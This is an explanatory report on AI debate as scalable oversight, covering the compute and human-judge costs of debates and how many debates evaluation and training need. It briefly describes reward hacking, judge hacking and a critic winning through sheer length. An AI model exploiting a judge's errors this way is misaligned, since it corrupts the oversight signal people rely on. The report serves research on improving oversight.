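# How many judged debates evaluation and reinforcement-learning training need, and what they cost

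## What is a judged debate, and what is the objection to its cost?

Debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems on questions that the supervisor cannot easily answer alone. Two AI models argue over an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge decides which model is right. Researchers study debate as a form of scalable oversight, the attempt to keep supervision accurate as AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them. A debate costs more than asking a judge whether an answer is correct, because the models must produce arguments and the judge must read them. Whether the extra cost makes debate impractical depends on how many debates a developer needs and for what purpose.

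### The game and its players

Judged debate comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper written at the AI company OpenAI. Two models see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, and one model's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of considerations. The debate follows a single line of argument to a point that the judge can settle, so it can be short even when the complete case for an answer would be enormous. The method depends on the empirical claim that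 telling a lie is harder than refuting one.

Much recent work uses a less symmetrical version, in which a proposer gives an answer and a critic examines or attacks it. If the task is to write a program, for example, the proposer writes it, the critic names an input on which it fails, and the judge only has to check that input. The critic's instructions vary. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree with the proposer when it finds the answer correct. In other versions, the critic gains only when the proposer loses.

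A judged debate is one complete exchange between debaters on one question, followed by one verdict, which may combine several votes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sampled an AI judge eight times on each exchange and averaged the votes. If the proposer won six of the eight votes, it scored 0.75 and the critic scored 0.25. The eight votes count as one judged debate, although the judge has to run eight times.

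Experimenters measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody argues back. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had the consultant argue once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, while the judge asked questions. They concede that this baseline is probably easy to beat, since half of the consultancies argue for a false answer. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend. Direct question-answering is a simpler baseline, in which the judge answers without help. Debate looks very expensive next to a direct answer, but much less so next to consultancy, which already has a model writing arguments and a judge reading them.

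### Training by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and a person or a program scores the attempt with a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-reward attempts more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout, and each adjustment, computed from a batch of rollouts, is called a training step. A training run consists of many steps.

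In mathematics and code, a program can often compute the reward by checking the answer. No such program exists for a research plan or a summary of a long document, so developers rely on the judgement of people or other models. A model in training then tends to learn whatever its judge rewards by mistake, which is called reward hacking. Debate is meant to help by showing the judge an opponent's objections alongside the answer. But either debater can learn to win by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, which researchers call judge hacking.

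In debate training, each rollout is one whole debate, and the verdict supplies the reward. In the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, a single model played both proposer and critic, and roughly half of each batch trained it in each role. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that shares the paper's title, that they keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment. Irving and colleagues had the same plan in 2018. Users of the finished model therefore do not wait or pay for a debate each time they ask a question.

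### Evaluation is three different jobs

An evaluator averages the verdicts on many questions into a measurement, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct, and does not update the model. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on scalable oversight, observes that most existing experiments use debate this way and few use it as a reward signal.

Wrong verdicts affect evaluation and training differently. An evaluator can average over many verdicts, so random mistakes partly cancel, though a judge's consistent bias is a harder problem. In training, wrong verdicts also change the model's weights. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a mathematical study, finds that learning through debate is brittle because the accuracy of what the model learns may suffer disproportionately when the judge is not fully reliable. This gives a reason to expect that a judge good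 enough for evaluation may not be good enough for training, although the formal result does not show how large the damage would be in a real training run.

"Evaluation" covers at least three jobs, however, and a count of debates means something different in each.

One use of judged debates is to measure how often a model answers correctly when the evaluator has no answer key. The judge's verdict takes the place of the key. Each question needs one debate, or two when the evaluator is comparing two models on the same questions.

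Another job is to measure how accurate a protocol makes the judge. The evaluator takes questions with known answers and runs the same ones through debate, consultancy and perhaps direct question-answering to see which leads to the fewest errors by the judge. Each combination of question, protocol and models is a separate run, so the number of runs grows quickly. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks, or 1,152 in all. Across its protocols, judges and other variations, it made about five million calls to language models, which is over 4,000 per question. One debate takes several calls, so the study ran far fewer than five million debates, but far more than 1,152. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, with five pairings of debater and judge across the two domains.

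The remaining job is to measure whether a model trained by debate gives better answers than it would have given otherwise. This means comparing training runs, so an evaluator needs at least one run with debate and one without, and more if results vary from run to run. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues compared debate training with a run in which the same judge scored the proposer alone, and with another in which a program rewarded correct answers. The cost of such an evaluation includes every debate held during training.

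Cheaper substitutes for a training run still require many model calls. Arcadia Alignment imitates training by sampling many possible moves and selecting those that score best with the judge. With 50 solutions to a question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, this takes about 52,500 calls to the debating model for one question. The group says the method cannot capture, among other things, whether a trick that fools the judge on one question would spread to others.

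Debates could also be used after deployment to check a model's suspicious actions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton mention this use but don't focus on it. The number of debates would then grow with the number of actions checked, so this use is separate from both a fixed evaluation and a training run.

### The cost objection

The cost objection is that developers will not adopt debate because it adds too much compute, human time or engineering. Irving and colleagues raised an early form of it in their 2018 proposal. They worried that a model might need more capacity to play the debate game than to know the answer. Systems trained by debate would then be weaker than their rivals, and developers would be less inclined to use debate. They also noted that a method that depends on human input may be at a disadvantage to training in a simulated environment, which produces samples much faster.

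The objection is strongest if we assume that debate works. In the 2026 result, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer and peak accuracy on mathematics problems rose by about two percentage points over training without a critic. Even if we take that result at face value, a developer has to pay for debate on every rollout before knowing whether the gain will appear. Elasky and colleagues found that debate made the judge more accurate than consultancy did in three of their five pairings and made no difference in the other two. In the 2024 experiments, debate had little or no advantage over direct question-answering on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The same money could buy a stronger judge or a longer training run. A competitor who spends it that way, or doesn't spend it at all, may release a comparable model sooner.

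Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines an alignment tax as any extra cost of making an AI system behave as intended. It distinguishes performance taxes, which make the finished model worse or more expensive to run, from development taxes and delays before release. Leike argues that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch. Debate training mostly avoids performance taxes, since users receive a single answer. Its costs are in development and delay, which a developer can absorb more of, within limits.

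People who raise the cost objection may mean any of four complaints, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

The most common objection is that debate multiplies the cost of each judgement. In 2024 a commentator on AI news wrote that the study by Kenton and colleagues did not discuss compute costs, which seemed to the commentator to be the central issue. The commentator cited a rough estimate from the chatbot Claude. If all the models cost the same to run, consultancy would cost 6 to 8 times as much as asking the question directly, and debate 8 to 10 times as much. Sampling several candidate arguments and keeping the best would multiply the cost again, as would using debaters larger than the judge. One of the study's researchers replied that these were the costs of running the protocol, but that it was intended for training. The cost of training is spread over all later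 use, which would typically take a single sample from the trained model. The researcher added that the team had not yet estimated the training cost and would be better placed to do so in its next project.

Both the objection and the reply are largely inconclusive. The estimate came without a worked calculation, and its own figures put debate only about a quarter to a third above consultancy, so most of the multiplier comes from having any argument at all. The multiplier also depends on the debate's format. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates and saw no measurable change in the judge's performance, which suggests that one critique can provide most of the benefit for less money. But they tested only the judging of answers, and in the 2026 training experiments an added rebuttal did help when the judge was especially weak. The reply is right that a $1 million surcharge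 on a training run adds only a tenth of a cent to each of a billion later answers, but the developer still has to pay the million dollars up front.

This suggests that the objection is about the total cost, which can be modest even when the multiplier is huge. Leike gives the example of alignment work that costs 1% as much as developing a new system. A tax of 1,000% raises it to 11%, which may be bearable. If judging takes up a share *s* of a budget and debate multiplies the cost of judging by *m*, the whole budget grows by a factor of 1 + *s*(*m* − 1). A tenfold multiplier on 1% of the budget adds 9%, while a threefold multiplier on 40% of it adds 80%. A multiplier is therefore weak evidence for or against the objection unless the share is also given.

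Human time is scarcer than compute. Irving and colleagues expected that people could not judge every debate, so they suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most debates. Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider fast human judgement hopelessly impractical for long tasks, where a single attempt can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They propose that people design the rules and audit the results while AI models do the judging. Replacing human judges with AI models may reduce accuracy, as the finding in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests. That paper's experiment gave each participant only one debate to judge, so that earlier debates could not influence later verdicts. With this design, the number of people needed grows in proportion to the number of debates.

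The last objection is that debate is harder to engineer. Kenton and colleagues report that debate training needed more steps to reach its best accuracy, complicated the software and made reinforcement learning harder in general. The proposer and critic may interfere with each other if they share weights, but separate weights would double the memory required. The critic also needed a word limit, because without one it soon won almost every debate by writing at length. A team has to do much of this work regardless of how many debates it runs.

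### The claim under test

A common reply to the cost objection is that debate should be used only for evaluation, which needs so few judged debates that the objection no longer applies. A debate that costs ten times as much as a direct answer still does when it is used for evaluation. If the claim is right, the savings come from running fewer debates, which reduces the compute bill and the hours of human judging. Evaluation also avoids the engineering needed to update the weights, although it adds other work, such as finding out how often the judge is wrong. Whether the claim holds depends on the kind of evaluation. It is most plausible for measuring a model's answers, where the unit is a single debate. It does not apply to testing whether debate training works, because that test has to include the training or some substitute for it.

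## What does one judged debate cost?

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, at one rate for text that the model reads and a higher rate for text that it writes. The price of a judged debate is therefore the price of what the debaters read and write, plus the judge's votes. In training, the developer also pays to compute a gradient, the calculation that shows how each weight should change. In symbols,

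cost = *R* × *r* + *W* × *w* + *V* × *v* + *G* × *g*

Here *R* and *W* are the numbers of tokens the debaters read and write, *V* is the number of votes, and *G* is the number of tokens that enter the gradient computation, which is zero in an evaluation. Each lowercase letter is the price of one unit of the corresponding quantity.

### A worked bill

In 2026, a small team trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model with downloadable weights, to debate competition mathematics problems, and published a token count for one debate. The proposer reasons privately and writes a solution, then the critic reasons privately and writes a critique. The proposer replies, and the critic responds last. The team counted each of these six pieces of text at its limit of 768 tokens, which gives about 4,500 tokens of writing.

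Reading adds up faster than writing because a model must read everything in view before it writes the next piece. The proposer starts with only its instructions, about 200 tokens. By the final turn, the critic has four earlier pieces in view: its private reasoning, the solution, the first critique and the reply. On average, a model reads about two earlier pieces before writing, or 1,750 tokens with the instructions, so the six pieces require about 10,000 tokens of reading. To compute the gradient, the training algorithm processes about 3,500 tokens from the proposer's side of the debate and 4,200 from the critic's, a total the team rounded to 8,000.

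| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10,000 | $0.12 | 0.12 cents |
| Writing | 4,500 | $0.30 | 0.14 cents |
| Debate without gradient | | | 0.26 cents |
| Gradient | 8,000 | $0.36 | 0.29 cents |
| Debate with gradient | | | 0.54 cents |

A debate thus costs about a quarter of a cent in an evaluation and half a cent in training. These figures are probably a little high, since some pieces will be shorter than the limit.

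The bill does not list the judge's cost separately. As a rough estimate, one vote costs 0.06 cents at the same prices if the judge reads the four public pieces and 200 tokens of instructions, and writes 768 tokens before voting. This adds about a quarter to the cost of an evaluation debate. The team used either the same model or a smaller one as the judge, so the true cost may be lower.

A model that answers the question without a debate still has to reason and write a solution, which accounts for about 0.06 cents of the total cost. The debate adds the other 0.2 cents or so, plus the cost of the judge's extra reading.

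### The same debate with stronger models

Frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, cost much more per token. Their prices change often, so this estimate assumes $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. The same debate then costs 5 cents for reading and 11 cents for writing. One vote by a judge at the same rates adds about 3.6 cents, for a total of about 20 cents. That is roughly 60 times the price with the mid-sized model, but a thousand such debates would still cost only about $200. A developer that runs its own model pays for hardware and electricity instead of the list price, and may pay less.

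The format of the debate can affect the cost as much as the choice of model. The table below changes one feature at a time. Every row includes one vote unless noted, and none includes a gradient.

| Debate | Mid-sized model | Frontier model (assumed rates) |
|---|---|---|
| Ends after the first critique | 0.2 cents | 12 cents |
| Full format, as above | 0.3 cents | 20 cents |
| Two further turns | 0.5 cents | 29 cents |
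| Eight votes | 0.8 cents | 45 cents |
| 10,000 more tokens of hidden reasoning before each of the four public turns | 1.5 cents | $1.20 |
| About a million-token transcript, which the critic, proposer and judge each read once | 36 cents | $15 |
| The same transcript with eight votes | $1.20 | $50 |

Two more turns add only a third to the writing but nearly double the reading, because each speaker rereads the transcript. If turns are equally long, total reading grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Some providers charge less for text that a model has already processed, which reduces the added cost. Ending after one critique saves about 40%, and Elasky and colleagues did so without measurable loss.

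Repeated votes are expensive for the same reason. Each vote in the table includes the cost of another reading of the transcript, so eight votes, the number Google DeepMind used in training, more than double the price. Reading the transcript once and sampling eight verdicts from it would add only the cost of the extra writing.

Hidden reasoning has a larger effect on cost, and it does not appear in the transcript. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the debaters reasoned in a private section, and the judge saw only their arguments. A debate with a short transcript can therefore be expensive. At the assumed frontier rates, 40,000 tokens of hidden reasoning cost a dollar, several times as much as everything else in the debate. They do not add to the judge's input cost, because the judge does not read them.

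Discarded drafts are also missing from the transcript. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) limited each debate to 900 words, with three rounds of up to 150 words per debater. They chose each of the six arguments from 16 candidates, using a second model to rate how persuasive each candidate was. They also generated three drafts for every candidate so that they could reject drafts of the wrong length, which makes 288 drafts for six published arguments. The debaters worked from a story of about 7,000 tokens. If a model rereads the story for each argument, the story alone accounts for 42,000 tokens of reading, four times the reading in the mathematics debate. The judge model ran twice on every debate, with the order of the debaters swapped, because it tended to favour one position.

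It isn't clear that these extras are worth paying for. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but they tested this on a single reading-comprehension task. Across nine tasks, Kenton and colleagues found that changing the number of turns, choosing among several candidate arguments and using both answer orders had little effect on accuracy. An evaluator can start with the plain format and add extras only if a pilot shows that they help.

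A debate costs much more when it is about the transcript of an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, because the transcript can be very long. At the assumed frontier rates, reading a million tokens once costs $5. If the critic, proposer and judge each read a transcript of that length, the reading alone costs $15, or $50 if the judge votes eight separate times and rereads it for each vote. Showing the judge only the disputed passage would save money, but the critic would still have to read much of the transcript to find that passage.

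### The price of a human verdict

A human judge costs far more than a short debate does. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, paid online participants $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes, or $18 an hour. Participants earned another $0.50 if they picked the true culprit in a debate about a detective story. Each person judged one main debate, and the 15 minutes also covered a questionnaire, instructions, a practice round and questions afterwards. The researchers discarded 31 of 400 submissions because the participant failed a check on the story or read too fast. If all 400 people received the base payment, each usable verdict cost between $4.88 and $5.42 before the recruitment platform's fee, depending on how many earned the bonus.

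Judges who return for several debates need less of this preparation per verdict. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), they earned about $16 an hour and averaged about 11 minutes per task, or just under $3. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements in over a thousand hours, or a little more than nine minutes each, though these include consultancies and other conditions as well as debates. At $16 to $18 an hour, each judgement would cost about $2.50 to $2.80.

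Reading accounts for less than half of that time. At an ordinary pace of 240 words a minute, a 900-word transcript takes under four minutes to read. Judges presumably spend the rest rereading, weighing the arguments and recording an answer, so halving the transcript's length might not halve the cost of a verdict.

Recruiting judges can raise the price further. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports average pay of £16.93 and £19.63 an hour in its two debate conditions, compared with £11.48 for consultancy. The researchers raised pay partly to get people to join promptly, since sessions needed several judges at once. They kept 507 responses from about 690 participants across five experiments, or one usable response for about every 1.4 people recruited.

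All these figures come from short debates on questions that need no specialist training. A judge who understands software or biology would cost more and probably take longer over a hard question. A rough assumption for such a judge is 15 minutes at $40 an hour, or $10 per verdict. A senior specialist could easily cost several times that.

Debates may take less of the judge's time than consultancies, in which only one side argues. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hired people, most of them competitive debaters, to argue about short stories that the judge had not read. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. When GPT-4 did the arguing, the averages were 3.8 and 4.2, so most of the saving disappeared. Stronger models might restore it, but we can't tell from this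 experiment.

Stopping debates early is a risky way to save money. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the human debates judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Letting judges ask questions may be a poor use of their time. Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy whether judges questioned the debaters or read a finished transcript.

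Several people can also judge the same debate. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six human judgements on a question, accuracy in debate reached as much as 98%, compared with about 88% for one judge. Six verdicts cost $18 at $3 each, or $60 at $10 each.

Even a single $3 human verdict costs over a thousand times as much as a quarter-cent debate, and about 18 times as much as 16 cents of argument from a frontier model. There is therefore little point in saving money on the debaters when the judge is human. Giving them more tokens would be better if it made the judge's task quicker or the verdict more reliable. The debaters would cost more than the judge only if the transcript were very long, and a person could not read such a transcript in full. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 52 hours to read and cost about $2,000 at $40 an hour.

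### How little must a judge inspect?

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) uses complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are to solve, to measure how much reading debate can spare the judge. It defines *Debate Query Complexity* (DQC) for a yes-or-no function *f* of an *n*-bit input. One debater argues for yes and the other for no, and they take turns writing bits. The judge may look up single bits of the input or the transcript, choosing each one based on the bits already seen. DQC(*f*) is the smallest number of look-ups with which some debate always gives the right verdict when the honest debater plays well, whatever the dishonest debater writes.

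The judge can read only a few bits because one debater can point out the other's mistake. Suppose a circuit of *s* simple logic gates computes *f*, and each gate combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then looks up the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For a circuit of a million gates, that is about 23 bits, 20 of which identify the gate.

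The judge can read so little because Alice writes out a full account of the circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a debate with a much shorter transcript. The debaters start at the circuit's final gate and take turns pointing to the input that supports their side. After as many moves as the circuit has layers, they reach a single bit of the original input, and the judge checks it. If a circuit has a million gates in 1,000 layers, this debate takes 1,000 moves, and the judge reads about 1,000 bits. Alice's full account takes a million moves, but the judge reads only 23 bits. If each move took one token, writing that account would cost $25 at the assumed frontier rate.

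The paper's main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = { *f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*) }

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the input, however long that takes. The suffix "/poly" lets the computer use a modest amount of extra information that depends only on the input's length. Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 that debates of polynomial length can decide the problems in PSPACE. The new theorem shows that the judge needs to inspect at most a logarithmic number of bits. This works because the judge's own work becomes part of the debate. Alice writes out every step of the calculation that the judge would have done, Bob points to a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step.

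Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that any function that depends on all *n* input bits needs at least log₂ *n* queries, which is about 20 for a million bits. As an example, they say that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries however complex the problem is, but this is better read as a minimum. The upper limit depends on the size of the circuit, and is about 43 for a circuit with a trillion gates. The difference hardly matters in practice, since 43 bits is still a tiny amount of text.

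*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) uses a different model, which counts human judgements instead of bits. In its example, a claim is true if most of the papers in a field support it, and Alice lists two thirds of them as supporting it. If the claim is false, she must have wrongly listed at least a sixth of all the papers. Those make up at least a quarter of her list, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one listed paper at random. If Alice instead lists 50 of 99 papers, a single error could reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol therefore makes Alice lose if her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

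The sensitivity measure ρ is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If the debaters break the claim down *d* times before a person judges one final piece, a false claim fails with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. Each run of the protocol uses one human judgement, and catching a false claim almost every time takes on the order of ρ^*d* × log *n* runs. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can work with fewer than about ρ^*d* judgements if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and all the final questions are different.

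A reliable verdict can therefore cost much more than one debate, even if each debate needs only one human judgement. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the guaranteed chance of exposing a false claim is 1 in 64 per run. Raising it to 95% takes about 190 runs, or $1,900 at $10 per judgement. A real debater might be easier to catch than the worst case, so fewer runs might be enough. Checking everything would cost far more, because 99 sub-claims at each level would produce 970,299 final pieces to judge.

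We can't tell from either result how many minutes a judgement takes. In the February model, a query reveals a bit whose meaning the judge already knows, and the circuit specifies exactly how to check it. In a real argument, the disputed step might be "this experiment controlled for age", which is a single yes-or-no question but may take an afternoon to answer. The judge may also have to read the surrounding argument to understand what the step means and why it matters.

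The February theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob always finds the faulty step if there is one. Real models may be unable to find the flaw in a long argument even when they can tell that its conclusion is false, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Under the October protocol, Bob needs to understand only how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their bound holds when debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between actual language models show the same logarithmic growth.

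In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the debaters quoted only 3.5% of the story on average, so the judge saw very little of it. The transcripts of their sessions still averaged about 1,000 words, because the judge also needed the arguments explaining what the quotations meant.

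## How many debates does an evaluation need if the judge is always right?

If the judge never makes a mistake, the only uncertainty comes from which questions the evaluator happened to pick and which answers the model happened to give. The numbers of debates needed in this case are minimums, because judge errors raise them. They also apply to experiments that score a judge against known answers, since the answer key takes the place of a perfect judge.

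### Measuring one model

Suppose a model answers a share *p* of all questions of some kind correctly, and an evaluator estimates *p* from *n* debates, each on a different question. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.5 and 100 debates, the standard error is 5 percentage points. In about 95% of evaluations, the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so a range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate is a 95% confidence interval. For a margin of *h* on each side, the evaluator needs

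*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *h*²

The costs in the table assume the model is right half the time. They use the earlier estimates of 20 cents per debate between frontier models when an AI judge votes once, and about $10.16 when a specialist gives the verdict instead.

| Margin | Debates if *p* = 50% | Debates if *p* = 90% | Cost with an AI judge | Cost with a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 385 | 140 | $77 | $3,900 |
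| ±3 points | 1,070 | 385 | $210 | $10,900 |
| ±1 point | 9,600 | 3,460 | $1,900 | $98,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of debates. An accuracy of 50% requires the most debates, so it is a safe assumption when the evaluator knows nothing about the model. A more accurate model needs fewer debates for the same margin, but that margin may be too wide. A result of 90% ± 3 points means the model's error rate could be anywhere from 7% to 13%, a range in which the highest rate is nearly twice the lowest.

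The formula treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population. The US standards agency NIST, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An evaluator who cares only about the fixed set needs fewer debates, because the choice of questions no longer adds uncertainty. Suppose the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance of a single score is then 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from randomness in the model's answer. Only the 1/6 matters for the fixed set, so a margin of 3 points takes about 710 debates instead of 1,070. Most evaluators need the larger number because they want to know how a model will do on questions they haven't asked.

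### Comparing two models

To find out which of two models is better, an evaluator needs enough debates to tell a real difference from chance. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Its minimum detectable effect is the smallest difference it detects with that power.

Small tests miss real differences, and they also exaggerate the ones they find, because only an unusually large result stands out from the noise. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated how small an improvement several popular language benchmarks could detect. One benchmark, with 1,725 questions, could reliably detect improvements of about 1.6 points or more over the best model of the time, but the improvements researchers had claimed on it averaged 0.6 points.

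An evaluator can improve a comparison at no extra cost by giving both models the same questions. If the set happens to be easy, both scores rise and the difference between them changes less. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions that such a paired comparison needs:

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × (ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/*K*<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>²/*K*<sub>B</sub>) / δ²

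- *n* is the number of independent questions.
- δ is the minimum detectable effect, so 0.03 means 3 percentage points.
- α is the probability of reporting a difference when there is none. At the usual 5%, *z*<sub>α/2</sub> is 1.96.
- β is the probability of missing a true difference of size δ. For 80% power, β is 20% and *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.84.
- ω² is the variance, across questions, of the gap between the two models' chances of success. It is small if the models find the same questions hard.
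- σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are the variances that come from the luck of a single answer by model A or model B, averaged over the questions.
- *K*<sub>A</sub> and *K*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of answers that the evaluator samples from each model on each question.

In Miller's example, an evaluation has to detect a difference of 3 points with 80% power. The example sets ω² to 1/9 and ignores the randomness of individual answers. Since (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85, the evaluation needs 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969 questions.

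The value of 1/9 seems to be a slip. Miller assumes that each model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. Those assumptions give 1/12, and 727 questions would be enough. A correlation of one third would give 1/9. The estimates below keep 1/9 because it is more cautious and the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

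Leaving out the luck of individual answers matters much more. This is reasonable when the model answers with a single token, because the evaluator can read the probability of the correct answer directly. In a debate, the proposer reasons at length before it answers, so the evaluator sees only the answers the model happens to produce. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, σ² is 1/6 for each model. With one answer per question, the formula gives 7.85 × (1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6) / 0.03², or about 3,880 questions, four times as many as before.

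The evaluator can average out some of this luck by sampling several answers to each question. But each new answer from either of the two models being tested needs its own debate.

| Answers per model per question | Questions | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,880 | 7,750 |
| 2 | 2,420 | 9,690 |
| 4 | 1,700 | 13,570 |
| 8 | 1,330 | 21,320 |

Using eight answers per question instead of one cuts the number of questions by about two thirds but nearly triples the number of debates. One answer per question always requires the fewest debates, because each new question helps average out variation between questions as well as variation between answers to the same question. If the judge is always right, extra votes on the same debate add no information.

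Repeated answers are worthwhile when good questions are scarce or expensive. If a question costs *q* to write and a debate costs *c*, the cheapest number of answers per question is √(σ²*q* / (ω²*c*)), which is √(1.5*q*/*c*) with the values above. For a $10 question, that is about nine answers if a debate costs 20 cents, and about one if a specialist judges each debate for $10.

Evaluators sometimes try to remove the randomness in a model's answers by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how much those answers vary. Miller advises against this. At the lowest setting, the model may always get a question right if it used to do so 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it used to be right 40% of the time. This removes the randomness within each question but increases the variance between questions, which sampling more answers can't reduce. In Miller's example, that variance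 triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

The figures of 1/9 and 1/6 are only illustrations. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed data from more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. With one answer per question, the variance of the difference between two similarly accurate models was usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is their accuracy. At 50% accuracy, detecting a 3-point difference would then take about 2,180 questions and 4,360 debates, a little over half of what Miller's illustrative figures imply. At 90%, it would take about 785 questions and 1,570 debates. Wang's data come from tests with answer keys, which fits the assumption of a perfect judge, but they include no debates.

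Wang also found that random variation in a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models tested separately must differ by about 11 points for the result to be statistically significant, meaning chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. Repeated answers are most useful in cases like this, where it is hard to add problems because the benchmark is already published.

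A simpler way to plan a paired comparison with one answer per question is to use *d*, the share of questions on which only one of the two models is right. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't show which model is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) therefore gives the minimum detectable effect as about 2.8 × √(*d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, this is 4 points if *d* is 20% and 2 points if *d* is 5%. A small pilot is enough to estimate *d* roughly.

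Comparing more than two models takes more questions, because each extra comparison is another chance to mistake noise for a difference. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) re-analysed published scores for nine models on a test of 14,042 questions. After a correction for the 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not use a paired test, which might separate more of the models. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 36 comparisons, this roughly doubles the number of questions needed.

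### Related questions and small samples

These formulas all assume that the questions are independent. Many debate experiments break this assumption by asking several questions about the same story, because writing or finding a new story takes more work than asking another question. If a model misunderstands the story, it may get all of those questions wrong, so ten questions about one story provide less information than ten questions about ten stories.

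Miller measured this effect on real benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but the correct figure was 1.34, about three times as large. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones would. On a mathematics test that repeats the same 250 problems in ten languages, the true standard error was 1.9 times the usual estimate. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.1 times the usual estimate.

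An evaluator can plan for this by multiplying the number of debates by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of questions in each group and *r* is the correlation between scores in the same group. With five questions per story and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2, so a margin of 5 points takes about 850 debates instead of 385. The same problem arises when an evaluator runs several debates about one AI agent's transcript, or counts eight sampled answers to one question as eight independent results.

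Confidence intervals are also less reliable in small samples. The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that the distribution of an average approaches as the sample grows. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, 95% confidence intervals contained that accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

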